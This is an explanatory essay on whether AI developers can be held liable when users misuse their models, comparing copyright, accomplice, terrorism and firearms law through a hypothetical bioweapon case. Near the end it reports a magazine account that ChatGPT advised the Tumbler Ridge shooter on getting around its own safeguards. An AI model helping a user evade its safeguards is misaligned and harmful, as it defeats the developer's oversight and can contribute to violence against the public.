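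Lyons (2026) defends the Cox ruling in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*. He argues that the threat of enormous damages for customers' actions would discourage companies from developing useful technology, and that responsibility should generally rest with the person who broke the law. He reads the ruling as extending the Betamax protection to online services, even where the provider could in theory monitor its customers. He expects AI developers to benefit. If someone uses a chatbot to write a story that infringes copyright, the developer is unlikely to be liable unless it designed or marketed the system for infringement.

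In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) concede many of the ruling's faults, including that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. They still defend the ruling because it replaced a confused set of lower-court decisions with a rule people can apply. They accept that a provider may knowingly serve Sotomayor's pirate, but point out that the power company and the shop that sells him a cable may do so too. They are less sure how the ruling applies to companies that host content, such as YouTube.

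The comparison with a power company fits Cox well but not a chatbot. A power company cannot tell from the current whether a customer is copying songs, and it supplies the same electricity to everyone. The developer of a hosted model receives each request in words, can have software check it, and supplies an answer written for that request. If a maker's continuing relationship with its users matters at all, it should matter more for AI than for nearly any earlier product.

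In April 2025, a year before the Cox ruling, a federal judge in New York allowed a newspaper's contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft to proceed. The judge distinguished the Betamax case partly because the two companies had an ongoing relationship with their users. Cox makes that reasoning much harder to sustain. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make such cases harder to win against companies whose tools some people use to infringe, and notes that Congress could change the rule. Lower courts may also find ways around the ruling, as Ochoa says one already has.

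### Why severity is missing

The Betamax rule has had the effect judges wanted. Americans kept their video recorders, and the film studios later earned a great deal by selling films on cassette, so the technology harmed the studios much less than they had claimed it would.

The rule doesn't consider how severe the harm is because severity hardly matters in copyright cases. The harm is financial, and a court can put a price on it. An owner who chooses not to prove actual losses can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. It makes sense for judges to err on the side of the inventor, because if they are too lenient towards a new technology, some owners lose royalties and Congress can step in later, but if they are too strict, the public might lose the technology.

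If a court wrongly excuses the maker of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, a million people could die, and no later payment would undo that. Yet under the Betamax test, a court would treat the model in the worked case the same as a photocopier, since both have substantial lawful uses. The test doesn't consider how severe the harm could be, so the result would be the same if the weapon could kill 100 million people.

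Another reason for the rule does not apply here. Patents and copyrights are monopolies, and the courts did not want their owners to gain control over ordinary products they had not created. People who fear an epidemic have no monopoly to extend and nothing to gain from controlling the market for chatbots, so a court has less reason to be suspicious of what they ask for. The argument about innovation still applies, because a developer that had to pay for every misuse of a general-purpose model might never release one.

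### When is "it's general-purpose" a good excuse?

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor could. He argued that if the law held such creators liable, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate risky applications in areas such as health care and critical infrastructure.

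Regulating applications works well when there is an application to regulate. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis is licensed, easy to find and likely to be deterred by penalties. A person planning an attack at home is none of these, so in the worked case the model's developer may be the only party involved that the law can reach before the misuse happens.

In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find this excuse natural-sounding but puzzling, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. They argue that the appeal to generality is persuasive in some circumstances and not in others, and they examine generative AI on that basis.

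Sony could not have stopped illegal recording without also stopping much of the legal recording. Suppliers of general-purpose tools often face this problem, and the copyright cases suggest that it is a much better defence than a high percentage of lawful use. A developer that can block 50 dangerous questions about pathogens while answering the rest has this problem only to the extent that vaccine researchers need answers to the same 50. The model's generality is a reason to let the developer offer it, but does not justify leaving out the filter.

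In 2007, the legal scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed replacing the Betamax rule with a test from product liability, the law on injuries that products cause. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, and whether the reduction in harm would have outweighed the loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the available alternatives would have spoiled the recorder for honest viewers and done little for the studios.

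For an AI model, the comparison would have to include how the developer runs the service as well as how it designed the software. A court could look at whether the developer hired people to attack the model before release, filtered requests and answers, cut off repeat offenders and let outside researchers search for weaknesses. This would hold developers to a considerably higher standard than the Cox ruling does.

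A test based on feasible safeguards would also be harder to apply than the Betamax test. AI changes so quickly that a safeguard might go from impractical to standard within six months, and developers keep many of their methods secret, so a court would struggle to establish what was feasible on a given date. The test might also discourage developers from inventing expensive safeguards, if inventing one made it compulsory. But it would at least let a court consider the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, which the Betamax test does not.

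The alternative-design test might also correct a bad incentive for companies to give up control over how their products are used. Copyright law has a second kind of secondary liability, called *vicarious* liability, for a company that has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. It does not require knowledge of the infringement, and the Cox ruling did not change it. A company can reduce its exposure by giving up control, as Grokster and StreamCast did by operating without a central index like Napster's. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be releasing the model's weights. Under the alternative-design test, the developer would have to justify that choice.

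### Tools made for one unlawful purpose

Some AI products would fail even the Betamax test. Rules of this kind work best for a system with one recognisable job, as most AI systems once had. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) make the related point that many AI policy tools arose from concerns about task-specific systems and rest on assumptions that no longer hold for general-purpose ones.

The clearest example is an image generator built or retrained to produce child abuse material. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed for this, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had used the tool to make an image, so they could bring a case before any such use. Because these tools have no lawful users, the offence would restrict practically no lawful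 activity.

Legislatures can also set a lower bar for liability than "no substantial lawful use". The 1998 American statute that protects internet providers also prohibits the sale of devices for breaking the digital locks on films and other works. The ban covers devices designed primarily for that purpose and devices that have only a limited commercially significant purpose besides, so a few lawful uses do not excuse the seller.

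Neither approach would cover the model in the worked case, because nobody designed it for weapons. They could cover someone who downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to help with attacks and passes it on, though that person is likely to be breaking other laws already. A specialised biology model would be a difficult case, because a narrow purpose in biology does not reliably indicate a bad one. For example, a laboratory might train a model solely to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity. That is about as close to a weapons tool as legitimate science gets, but the model also has a substantial lawful use, because vaccine designers need the same predictions.

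### The worked case in a copyright court

Suppose one of the 100 would-be attackers succeeds, the victims' families sue the developer, and a court applies the rules of copyright to their claim. The outcome depends heavily on which version of those rules the court chooses.

| Test | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial lawful use (Betamax) | Not liable | Not liable |
| Inducement (Grokster) | Not liable unless the developer encouraged attacks | Not liable unless the developer encouraged attacks |
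| Cost of prevention (Aimster) | Liable only if 100 harmful users count as "substantial" misuse and a proportionate safeguard existed | The same, but few safeguards survive release |
| Aiding and abetting (Sotomayor in Cox) | Possibly liable if the developer knew what this user was planning | Almost certainly not liable, because the developer cannot see its users |
| Reasonable alternative design | Liable if a worthwhile safeguard was feasible | Depends on whether keeping the model hosted counts as an alternative design |

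Under the first two tests, which are now the only ones for contributory infringement, the developer wins easily. It would win even if its monitoring had flagged the attacker's account as a probable weapons project and it had kept the account open for the subscription revenue. Cox did something similar with its repeat infringers. The rule's main advantage is that it places no burden on the billion lawful users, but it also gives the developer no reason to spend money on prevention.

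The families' best argument on inducement would be that the model gave the attacker instructions. In Grokster, the Court cited instructing people how to infringe as an example of actively encouraging infringement, and a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen is giving instructions. An internet provider, by contrast, only carries what other people write. But inducement requires the supplier to have an unlawful purpose. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such questions and the attacker got around that training, the answer would be evidence of a faulty safeguard, not of a wish to help. The families would have a better case if the developer had advertised a model that answers anything.

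Posner's test looks more promising, because it takes the cost of prevention into account. If a filter costing $50 million a year halved the added danger, it would save 1,000 expected lives a year at $50,000 each. That is very cheap by the standards of safety regulation, even with a generous allowance for the inconvenience to biologists. But the provider has to justify its design only if the infringing uses are substantial, and here only 1 user in 10 million is harmful. A court would have to read "substantial" as referring to the harm, not the number of users. That would be a sensible reading, but Posner had no need to consider it, because most users of the service he was writing about were swapping copyrighted songs.

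Sotomayor's approach depends most on what a developer that hosts its model can see. Cox avoided liability under her approach because it knew only that someone on a connection had copied a song. An AI developer may have weeks of messages from one account, so it would know much more about what the user was doing. However, if the attacker had posed as a vaccine researcher, the developer would still lack the near-certainty that she requires.

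The open-weight developer is in much the same position as Sony in 1984, because it has no further contact with users once it has supplied the product. Under the cost-based tests, it could argue that filters were pointless because users can remove them with a little retraining. That is true of filters, but accepting the argument would put the developer with the more dangerous product in the stronger legal position. A court could avoid this by treating the decision to release the weights as the design choice. It would then have to weigh however many of the 2,000 expected deaths a year hosting the model would prevent against everything that people can do only with a model of their own.

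But the families would not be suing for copyright infringement, and courts hearing other kinds of claim do not have to follow Cox. Lyons, who welcomes the ruling, acknowledges that it does not require intent for every claim against an intermediary. Even trademark law, which is closely related to copyright, has a different rule. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa describes this as almost the same standard that the Court rejected in Cox. For deaths and injuries, the nearest equivalent to contributory infringement is aiding and abetting. The Court has recently considered it in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a case about terrorists on social media, and in Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers.

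## Does knowing that some users will do harm make the supplier responsible?

Knowing that some users will do harm usually does not make the supplier responsible. Under American accomplice law, a shopkeeper who sells rope and knows that some customer will eventually misuse it is not an accomplice to the crime. The supplier must also want the crime to succeed. Few suppliers admit to wanting this, so most disputes are about when a court can infer it from what the supplier knew. Courts infer it more readily when the goods are dangerous, and perhaps when the crime is serious. A developer whose model can help with a biological weapon therefore has more reason to worry about accomplice law than about copyright law.

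### Sugar and morphine

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that knowing their goods were going to illegal stills did not make suppliers conspirators. In 1937 and 1938, about 22 illegal stills were operating within 50 miles of Utica, New York, and local wholesalers supplied their sugar, yeast and cans. One wholesaler, Joseph Falcone, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months, and did far more business while the stills were running than before or after. Another refused a distiller credit because the distiller's business was "too risky". A jury convicted five suppliers of conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. The court reversed the convictions even though it assumed that the suppliers knew where their goods were going.

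The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), but on much narrower grounds. Prosecutors had accused the suppliers of joining a conspiracy among the distillers, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists. The evidence showed at most that the suppliers knew their goods would be used for illegal distilling. Prosecutors had not charged them with aiding and abetting the distilling, so the Court did not decide whether that charge would have succeeded.

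In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug wholesaler relied on *Falcone* before the U.S. Supreme Court and lost. The company sold morphine by post to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, roughly 300 times as much morphine. The company offered 50% discounts on narcotics and once sent him a red sticker suggesting that he stock up. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. When the Bureau later asked it to end the discounts, the company lowered its list price instead.

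The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. It reasoned that people can misuse anything, but some goods lend themselves to harm more than others, and some orders give the seller much clearer warning. Anyone could buy sugar and cans. Morphine required registration and an official order form, and once it left those channels its usual buyers were addicts. The Court compared sugar and cans to hunting rifles, and morphine to machine guns, whose usual private buyers were gangsters.

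This difference affects the proof of two separate things:

- **Knowledge.** Huge orders, sudden increases and hard selling might prove nothing about a sugar merchant. With goods that are both dangerous and restricted, the same facts can prove conclusively that the seller knows about the buyer's crime.
- **Intent.** Advertising and discounts can find new lawful customers for sugar. The lawful demand for morphine is nearly fixed, so a wholesaler that pushes sales well beyond it mostly creates illegal demand. If it does so for years and profits from the result, a jury can conclude that it has joined the buyer's enterprise.

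The Court still required proof of intent, although a product's inherent capacity for harm makes intent easier to prove. The Court accepted that a seller of restricted goods who makes a few careless sales is not a conspirator, and that even a regular supplier who knows about the crime has some leeway if it does not encourage the purchases.

On this reasoning, a general-purpose AI model is mostly like sugar, because anyone can use it lawfully and advertising it brings in more students and programmers. Detailed help with making a virus more dangerous is closer to morphine, because few people have a lawful need for it and most of them work at institutions that a supplier could identify. But the Court relied on the legal restrictions on morphine as well as its danger, and a developer's own policy of limiting such help to vetted users is not a legal restriction. A law requiring vetting would also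 make it easier to prove the intent of a developer that ignored it.

### When the crime itself is grave

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He told police that there were nine or ten and that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal found ample proof of knowledge but not of intent, and explained when knowledge can imply intent.

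The court in Lauria's case found three patterns in the earlier cases. A supplier may have a stake in the crime, for example by charging a prostitute an inflated rent. The product may have no lawful use, like marked cards. Or one buyer may order far more than lawful use would require, or criminals may make up a large part of the seller's trade. Lauria charged ordinary prices for an ordinary service, and there was no evidence that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes.

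But the judges also thought knowledge alone might be enough if the crime was serious. Their examples included an answering service that knows it is helping kidnappers collect a ransom, and a petrol seller who knows the buyer is making firebombs for terrorists. They reasoned that people have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from a serious crime than from a petty one. If everyone had to police minor offences, the intrusion into ordinary life might outweigh the benefit.

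Severity matters under this reasoning, but not under the Betamax test. With 1 harmful user in 10 million, the developer in the worked case would pass the proportion test, yet it might still be responsible if it knew that one particular user was preparing to cause an epidemic. The passage is a weak precedent, however. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, a minor offence, so the judges did not need to decide the rule for grave crimes, and they expressly left open whether knowledge is enough for every felony. They also meant "positive knowledge" of what a customer was doing, which is much more than a statistical certainty that some customers are criminals.

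### Terrorists among a billion users

The modern civil test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that imposes liability for damages on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

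The Court drew on an older three-part test. First, the person the defendant assisted must have committed a wrong that caused injury. Second, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in unlawful activity when it gave the assistance. Third, the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. Courts consider knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one calls for stronger evidence of the other. The test rests on the idea that an accomplice consciously takes part in the wrong and tries to help it succeed.

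The family satisfied the first two parts and failed the third. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The complaint mostly alleged a failure to act, and the Court found no duty to cut off customers after learning that they were using a service for crime. Even if that duty had existed, breaching it would not have turned distant inaction into knowing and substantial help with this attack. The deaths of 39 people did not lower the standard, so Lauria's idea about the gravity of the crime did not help the family.

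On 5 June 2025 the Court applied the same principles to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor over guns that traffickers smuggled to its drug cartels. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* gives the Mexican government's estimate of 200,000 smuggled guns a year. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over other people's crimes, so Mexico needed to show that the companies had broken a law on gun sales. It alleged that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were corrupt, failing to control their distributors, and designing and marketing some guns to appeal to cartels.

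An appeals court had let Mexico's case proceed. It imagined a gun manufacturer at the border that watches its products pass through a distributor and a dealer to ten buyers, eight of them known cartel agents, and then fills another order. The judges thought Mexico's allegations were fairly similar.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on a law blog, reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, two steps away from the crime, and Mexico had not named any corrupt dealer or identified a particular illegal sale. Mexico described tracing reports that could link guns to dealers, but said government agencies passed them on only sporadically.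 The marketing allegations didn't help Mexico either, because millions of law-abiding people like the same guns.

A stronger complaint would have identified a dealer, a sale and a manufacturer that knew about them, or shown special treatment like the discounts in Direct Sales. A plaintiff who makes a general accusation against an industry has to show assistance that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Kagan doubted whether knowingly selling to a corrupt dealer on the same terms as everyone else could be enough on its own. That leaves a disagreement with Lauria over whether a supplier is responsible if he keeps serving a customer he knows is planning a grave crime.

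### Statutes that require less than a wish for harm

For some very serious crimes, Congress has resolved part of that disagreement by making a supplier's knowledge enough to make it liable. The main provisions are in Title 18 of the United States Code.

| Provision | Conduct | Required knowledge or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A: support for terrorist crimes | Providing property or services, including training and expert advice | Knowing or intending that someone will use the support to prepare or commit a listed crime, such as a biological weapons offence |
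| Section 2339B: support for terrorist groups | Providing such support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knowing that the group has that designation or engages in terrorism |
| Section 175(a): biological weapons | Developing, producing, transferring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or organisation to do so | Acting knowingly, with the agent being for something other than a peaceful purpose |
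| Section 842(p): weapon instruction | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Either intending its use in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the particular recipient intends such a use |

Section 2339B goes furthest in holding suppliers responsible. In 2010 the Supreme Court confirmed that someone who supports a terrorist group can violate the statute without intending to further the group's terrorism, and it applied the statute to people who wanted to teach such groups peaceful ways of resolving disputes. Congress had reasoned that any help frees up a terrorist group's resources for violence.

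The biological weapons statute also has a lesser offence, section 175(b), which covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant planned to attack anyone, and, as with Tate's tablets, an excessive quantity can itself count against the defendant.

The weapon-instruction statute fits a chatbot best because it deals with information and expressly covers weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. A person who publishes instructions to the world is guilty only if he intends them to be used in a violent crime, but a person who gives them to someone he knows is planning such a crime is guilty even if he hopes the plan will fail.

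None of these provisions makes it a crime merely to know that an unidentified user will someday do harm. But they have one advantage over a civil claim, because prosecutors can act before an attack succeeds. In the worked case, an attack succeeds only about once every 300 years, but there are 100 attempts every year, and any of them could lead to a prosecution if the developer knowingly helped with it.

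### From general knowledge to a flagged account

Under these rules, a developer that knows only that some users misuse its model is in roughly the same position as the gun makers. If it knows which users are responsible, it can no longer rely on its customers being anonymous, though it may not have done enough to become an accomplice.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, compares two prosecutions that illustrate the difference between serving lawbreakers like any other customer and helping them avoid detection. American prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, edited advertisements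 to disguise what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two Backpage executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more.

The guide emphasizes how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. A chatbot gives very detailed help, since it writes a new answer for each user. Most developers resemble FedEx on the other two points. The detail is weaker evidence of intent than it was with Backpage, where employees chose to edit each advertisement, and it is weaker still if the developer trained the model to refuse requests for criminal help.

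Courts in California are considering claims against OpenAI, which had a warning about one user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's safety team flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence, and that the company did not tell the police. The province's lawsuit, which followed many by victims and their families, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police but chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it requires before going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge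 Shooting*.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting. In September, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits, and it made a further request on 7 December 2026. It denies having the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The courts have not yet ruled on whether the claims can proceed.

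The aiding and abetting claim looks difficult. Nothing reported so far suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack to happen, and 1,800 refusals are strong evidence that it didn't. However, the refusals could help the plaintiffs show that the company's systems repeatedly detected danger in one person's messages. The company's link to the crime is also closer than in Taamneh, because employees had discussed a particular user, who the province alleges planned the attack with the product.

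The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT may matter a great deal, and a judge recently refused OpenAI's request to keep all of them sealed. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* mentions an earlier report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. The reported advice resembles the help Backpage's staff gave advertisers, except that no OpenAI employee is known to have chosen to give it. Negligence does not require a wish for harm, so it is probably the plaintiffs' better claim, provided that the court finds a duty to act.

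### The worked case

If one of the 100 would-be attackers used the model and succeeded, the developer's legal responsibility would depend mostly on what it knew about that person while the model was still helping them.

| What the developer knew | Civil aiding and abetting | Weapon-instruction statute |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 of its billion users attempt attacks | Not liable | Not guilty |
| Software had flagged this account, and nobody had reviewed it | Very probably not liable | Not guilty unless the developer deliberately avoided the truth |
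| Staff had concluded that this user was planning an attack, and left the account open | Uncertain; Lauria's reasoning favours liability and Kagan's doubts count against it | Possibly guilty, if the model then gave weapon instructions |
| Nothing about this user, who had downloaded the weights | Not liable | Not guilty unless the developer intended such use |

An automatic flag is very weak evidence when the conduct is this rare, so the second row is less generous to the developer than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter catches 90 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. It will also flag about 10,000 innocent users, such as novelists, worried students and vaccine researchers. If the developer knows only that an account was flagged, the chance that it belongs to an attacker is less than 1%. If human reviewers then narrowed the list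 to 180 accounts, including all 90 attackers, each account would still have only a 50% chance of belonging to an attacker.

Two points in the third row are unsettled. A court would have to decide whether a developer "distributes" information when its model writes an answer that no employee has seen, and whose knowledge counts. A company is generally treated as knowing what its employees learn at work, but a classifier is not an employee, and the person who reviews an account may not know what the model writes for that account the next day.

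The open-weight developer is safest because liability depends on its state of mind when it gave the assistance. If the police tell it a month after release that a terrorist is using the model, that knowledge does not make the release a crime. It would be different if the developer gave the weights to someone whose plans it already knew.

Prosecutors could also accuse the developer of recklessly causing the deaths itself. In the 1970s, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the defect and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts this with the conviction of a California woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 threatening incidents. The developer in the worked case has a better defence than she had, because the added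 yearly risk is small and the model has a billion other users. That defence would be much weaker if the developer had rejected a cheap safeguard that its own staff recommended.

### Does monitoring create the liability?

To some extent it does, but the Supreme Court has twice treated general knowledge as insufficient, and a developer that never looks at its users' conversations has only that. A developer that hires investigators will eventually find a frightening account, and its records will show who saw it and what they decided. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could not allege that OpenAI's leaders ignored their own safety team if OpenAI had no such team reading the conversations. Lauria had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since he kept separate records of suspected prostitutes, partly for the convenience of the police.

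The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces this advantage of ignorance. A court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine would cover a manager who tells reviewers to stop reading an account because it looks like a weapons project, but probably not a developer that had never monitored anyone, because it has no belief about any particular user.

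Developers have only a limited incentive to avoid learning about misuse. They also monitor users to protect their reputations and stop fraud, and because Taamneh makes it hard to hold a company complicit for failing to act, they can investigate users with little risk of becoming accomplices. For the same reason, accomplice law gives them little reason to act on what they find. If courts adopted Lauria's stricter approach to grave crimes, developers would have more reason to close dangerous accounts, but also more reason to avoid discovering them.

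A legislature could avoid this trade-off by requiring developers to monitor, so that ignorance would itself be a breach, or by protecting developers that monitor and respond reasonably. American law on images of child abuse does neither completely. An online service that learns of such images must report them, but it has no general duty to search for them. Many large companies search anyway, which suggests that a duty triggered by knowledge doesn't always discourage searching.

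A duty to report suspected attackers would harm innocent users much more than a duty to report images, because words are more ambiguous. If the developer in the worked case reported every flagged account, the police would receive about 10,000 false reports for 90 true ones, and people with an innocent interest in disease might stop asking about it. Requiring human review first would spare most wrongly flagged users a visit from the police, but strangers would read more private conversations. None of these duties would cover people who use a downloaded model, so imposing them would give developers another reason to release the weights.

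## How does firearms law shield makers and still control who gets the product?

American firearms law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over shootings, but it also controls who may sell a gun and who may buy one. Congress created most of the controls in 1968 and added the protection from lawsuits in 2005. Together they look like a bargain in which makers escape liability for harm because the government already controls sales. The 2005 protection also depends on the earlier controls, because a manufacturer must have a federal licence to get it. Some legislators have proposed a similar exchange for AI developers, with safety duties in place of the licence.

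### Why Congress protected gun makers

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors. It argued that the industry was a *public nuisance* (an unreasonable interference with public health or safety) and had raised the city's police, fire department and hospital costs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) reports that plaintiffs representing 30 states eventually brought similar cases, partly to reduce the flow of guns into illegal markets.

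Supporters of a legal shield feared that a single successful suit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million injury and damage suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved gun companies. Both sides may have been right, since a few suits can threaten an industry if each plaintiff seeks to recover the costs of a whole city's gun violence.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars lawsuits against gun manufacturers, sellers and trade associations over harm that results from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, unless an exception applies (U.S. Code, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, 2022). The bar covers suits for court orders as well as money, and it ended suits already in progress. One reason Congress gave was that federal, state and local laws already regulated guns heavily.

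An earlier version of the bill would have let victims sue if a company's recklessness or gross negligence contributed to a death or injury. Congress dropped that provision. A gun maker can therefore consciously disregard a serious risk of misuse and still be shielded, as long as no exception applies.

The shield seems to have helped the industry. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that concluded the Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns.

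### What still gets through

The Act leaves room for six kinds of legal action:

- **Criminal transfer.** A victim can sue someone convicted of supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.
- **Negligent entrustment and negligence per se.** A victim can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously, if that person then did so. The same exception covers sellers whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence in itself.
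- **Knowing violation of a sales law.** A victim can sue a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a statute on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led directly enough to the harm.
- **Contracts and warranties.** A buyer can sue over a broken promise about the purchase.
- **Defects.** An injured person can sue over a faulty design or a manufacturing error. But if someone fired the gun deliberately in committing a crime, the crime counts as the sole legal cause and the claim fails.
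- **Government enforcement.** The Attorney General can still enforce federal gun laws.

A victim has to prove much less under negligent entrustment than under accomplice law. If a dealer sells a pistol to a customer who has said he is going to shoot his neighbour, the neighbour's family would not have to prove that the dealer wanted the shooting to happen. The exception applies only to "sellers", which the Act defines as importers, dealers and ammunition sellers. The duty therefore falls mainly on the business that deals with the customer, and a manufacturer two steps away is usually protected.

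Most of the litigation has been about the exception for knowing violations, and Mexico's case failed on it too. Courts disagree about which laws count under the exception. A federal appeals court decided that New York's general law on criminal nuisance did not count, but an Indiana court accepted that state's nuisance law. Plaintiffs do better with laws written specifically for guns. A court in New York let a victim sue a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer over *straw purchases*, in which someone who can pass a background check buys guns for someone who can't.

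The best-known success came after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. Victims' families argued that Remington, which made the rifle, had broken the state's law on unfair trade practices by promoting it for "waging war and killing human beings". Connecticut's highest court allowed the case to proceed. In 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the killer.

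California, New Jersey and New York have since passed laws on how companies sell guns that allow some of the lawsuits Congress had blocked. New York's 2021 law requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products from being sold or used illegally, and in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge to the whole law. The industry's allies want to block these suits again. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Office of Senator Curtis' *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would rewrite the Act's definitions and order courts to dismiss pending suits immediately.

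### Controls at the point of sale

Before 1968, a criminal could avoid a state's rules on buying guns in person by ordering one through the post. Congress responded that year with the Gun Control Act, which requires businesses that make, import or deal in guns to hold a federal licence and keep sales records. Manufacturers and importers must also mark each gun with a serial number, which lets the police trace a gun from a crime scene to its first buyer.

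Licensed dealers must run a background check before they hand a gun to a private buyer. Federal law prohibits several groups from having guns, including most people convicted of a serious crime, people under certain domestic-violence orders and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. The check is quick because it covers only the buyer's record, but for the same reason someone with a clean record who plans a murder will pass. Private owners who occasionally sell a gun do not need a licence, and federal law does not require them to check the buyer, though some states do.

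The rules for machine guns are much stricter. Since 1986 federal law has banned private ownership of newly made ones. Collectors can still buy older registered ones, but only with federal approval for each transfer.

RAND reviewed the research on the effects of gun laws and found moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce gun homicides. It gave its highest rating to the evidence that laws requiring owners to keep guns out of children's reach reduce deaths and injuries among young people. For most other laws and outcomes it examined, the evidence was inconclusive or missing. The effect of a single law is hard to isolate because states often change several laws at once, and states that pass strict laws differ from the others in many ways.

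Researchers struggle to measure the effects of gun controls even with tens of thousands of American gun deaths a year to study. In the worked case, there is only about one extra catastrophe every 500 years, so a regulator would have to rely on tests of the safeguards rather than death counts.

### When does a box of parts become a gun?

Controls on finished guns are easy to avoid if a buyer can finish the gun at home. Companies began selling kits of parts without licences, background checks or serial numbers, arguing that a kit is not yet a firearm. In 2017 police sent about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing, and by 2021 the number had passed 19,000.

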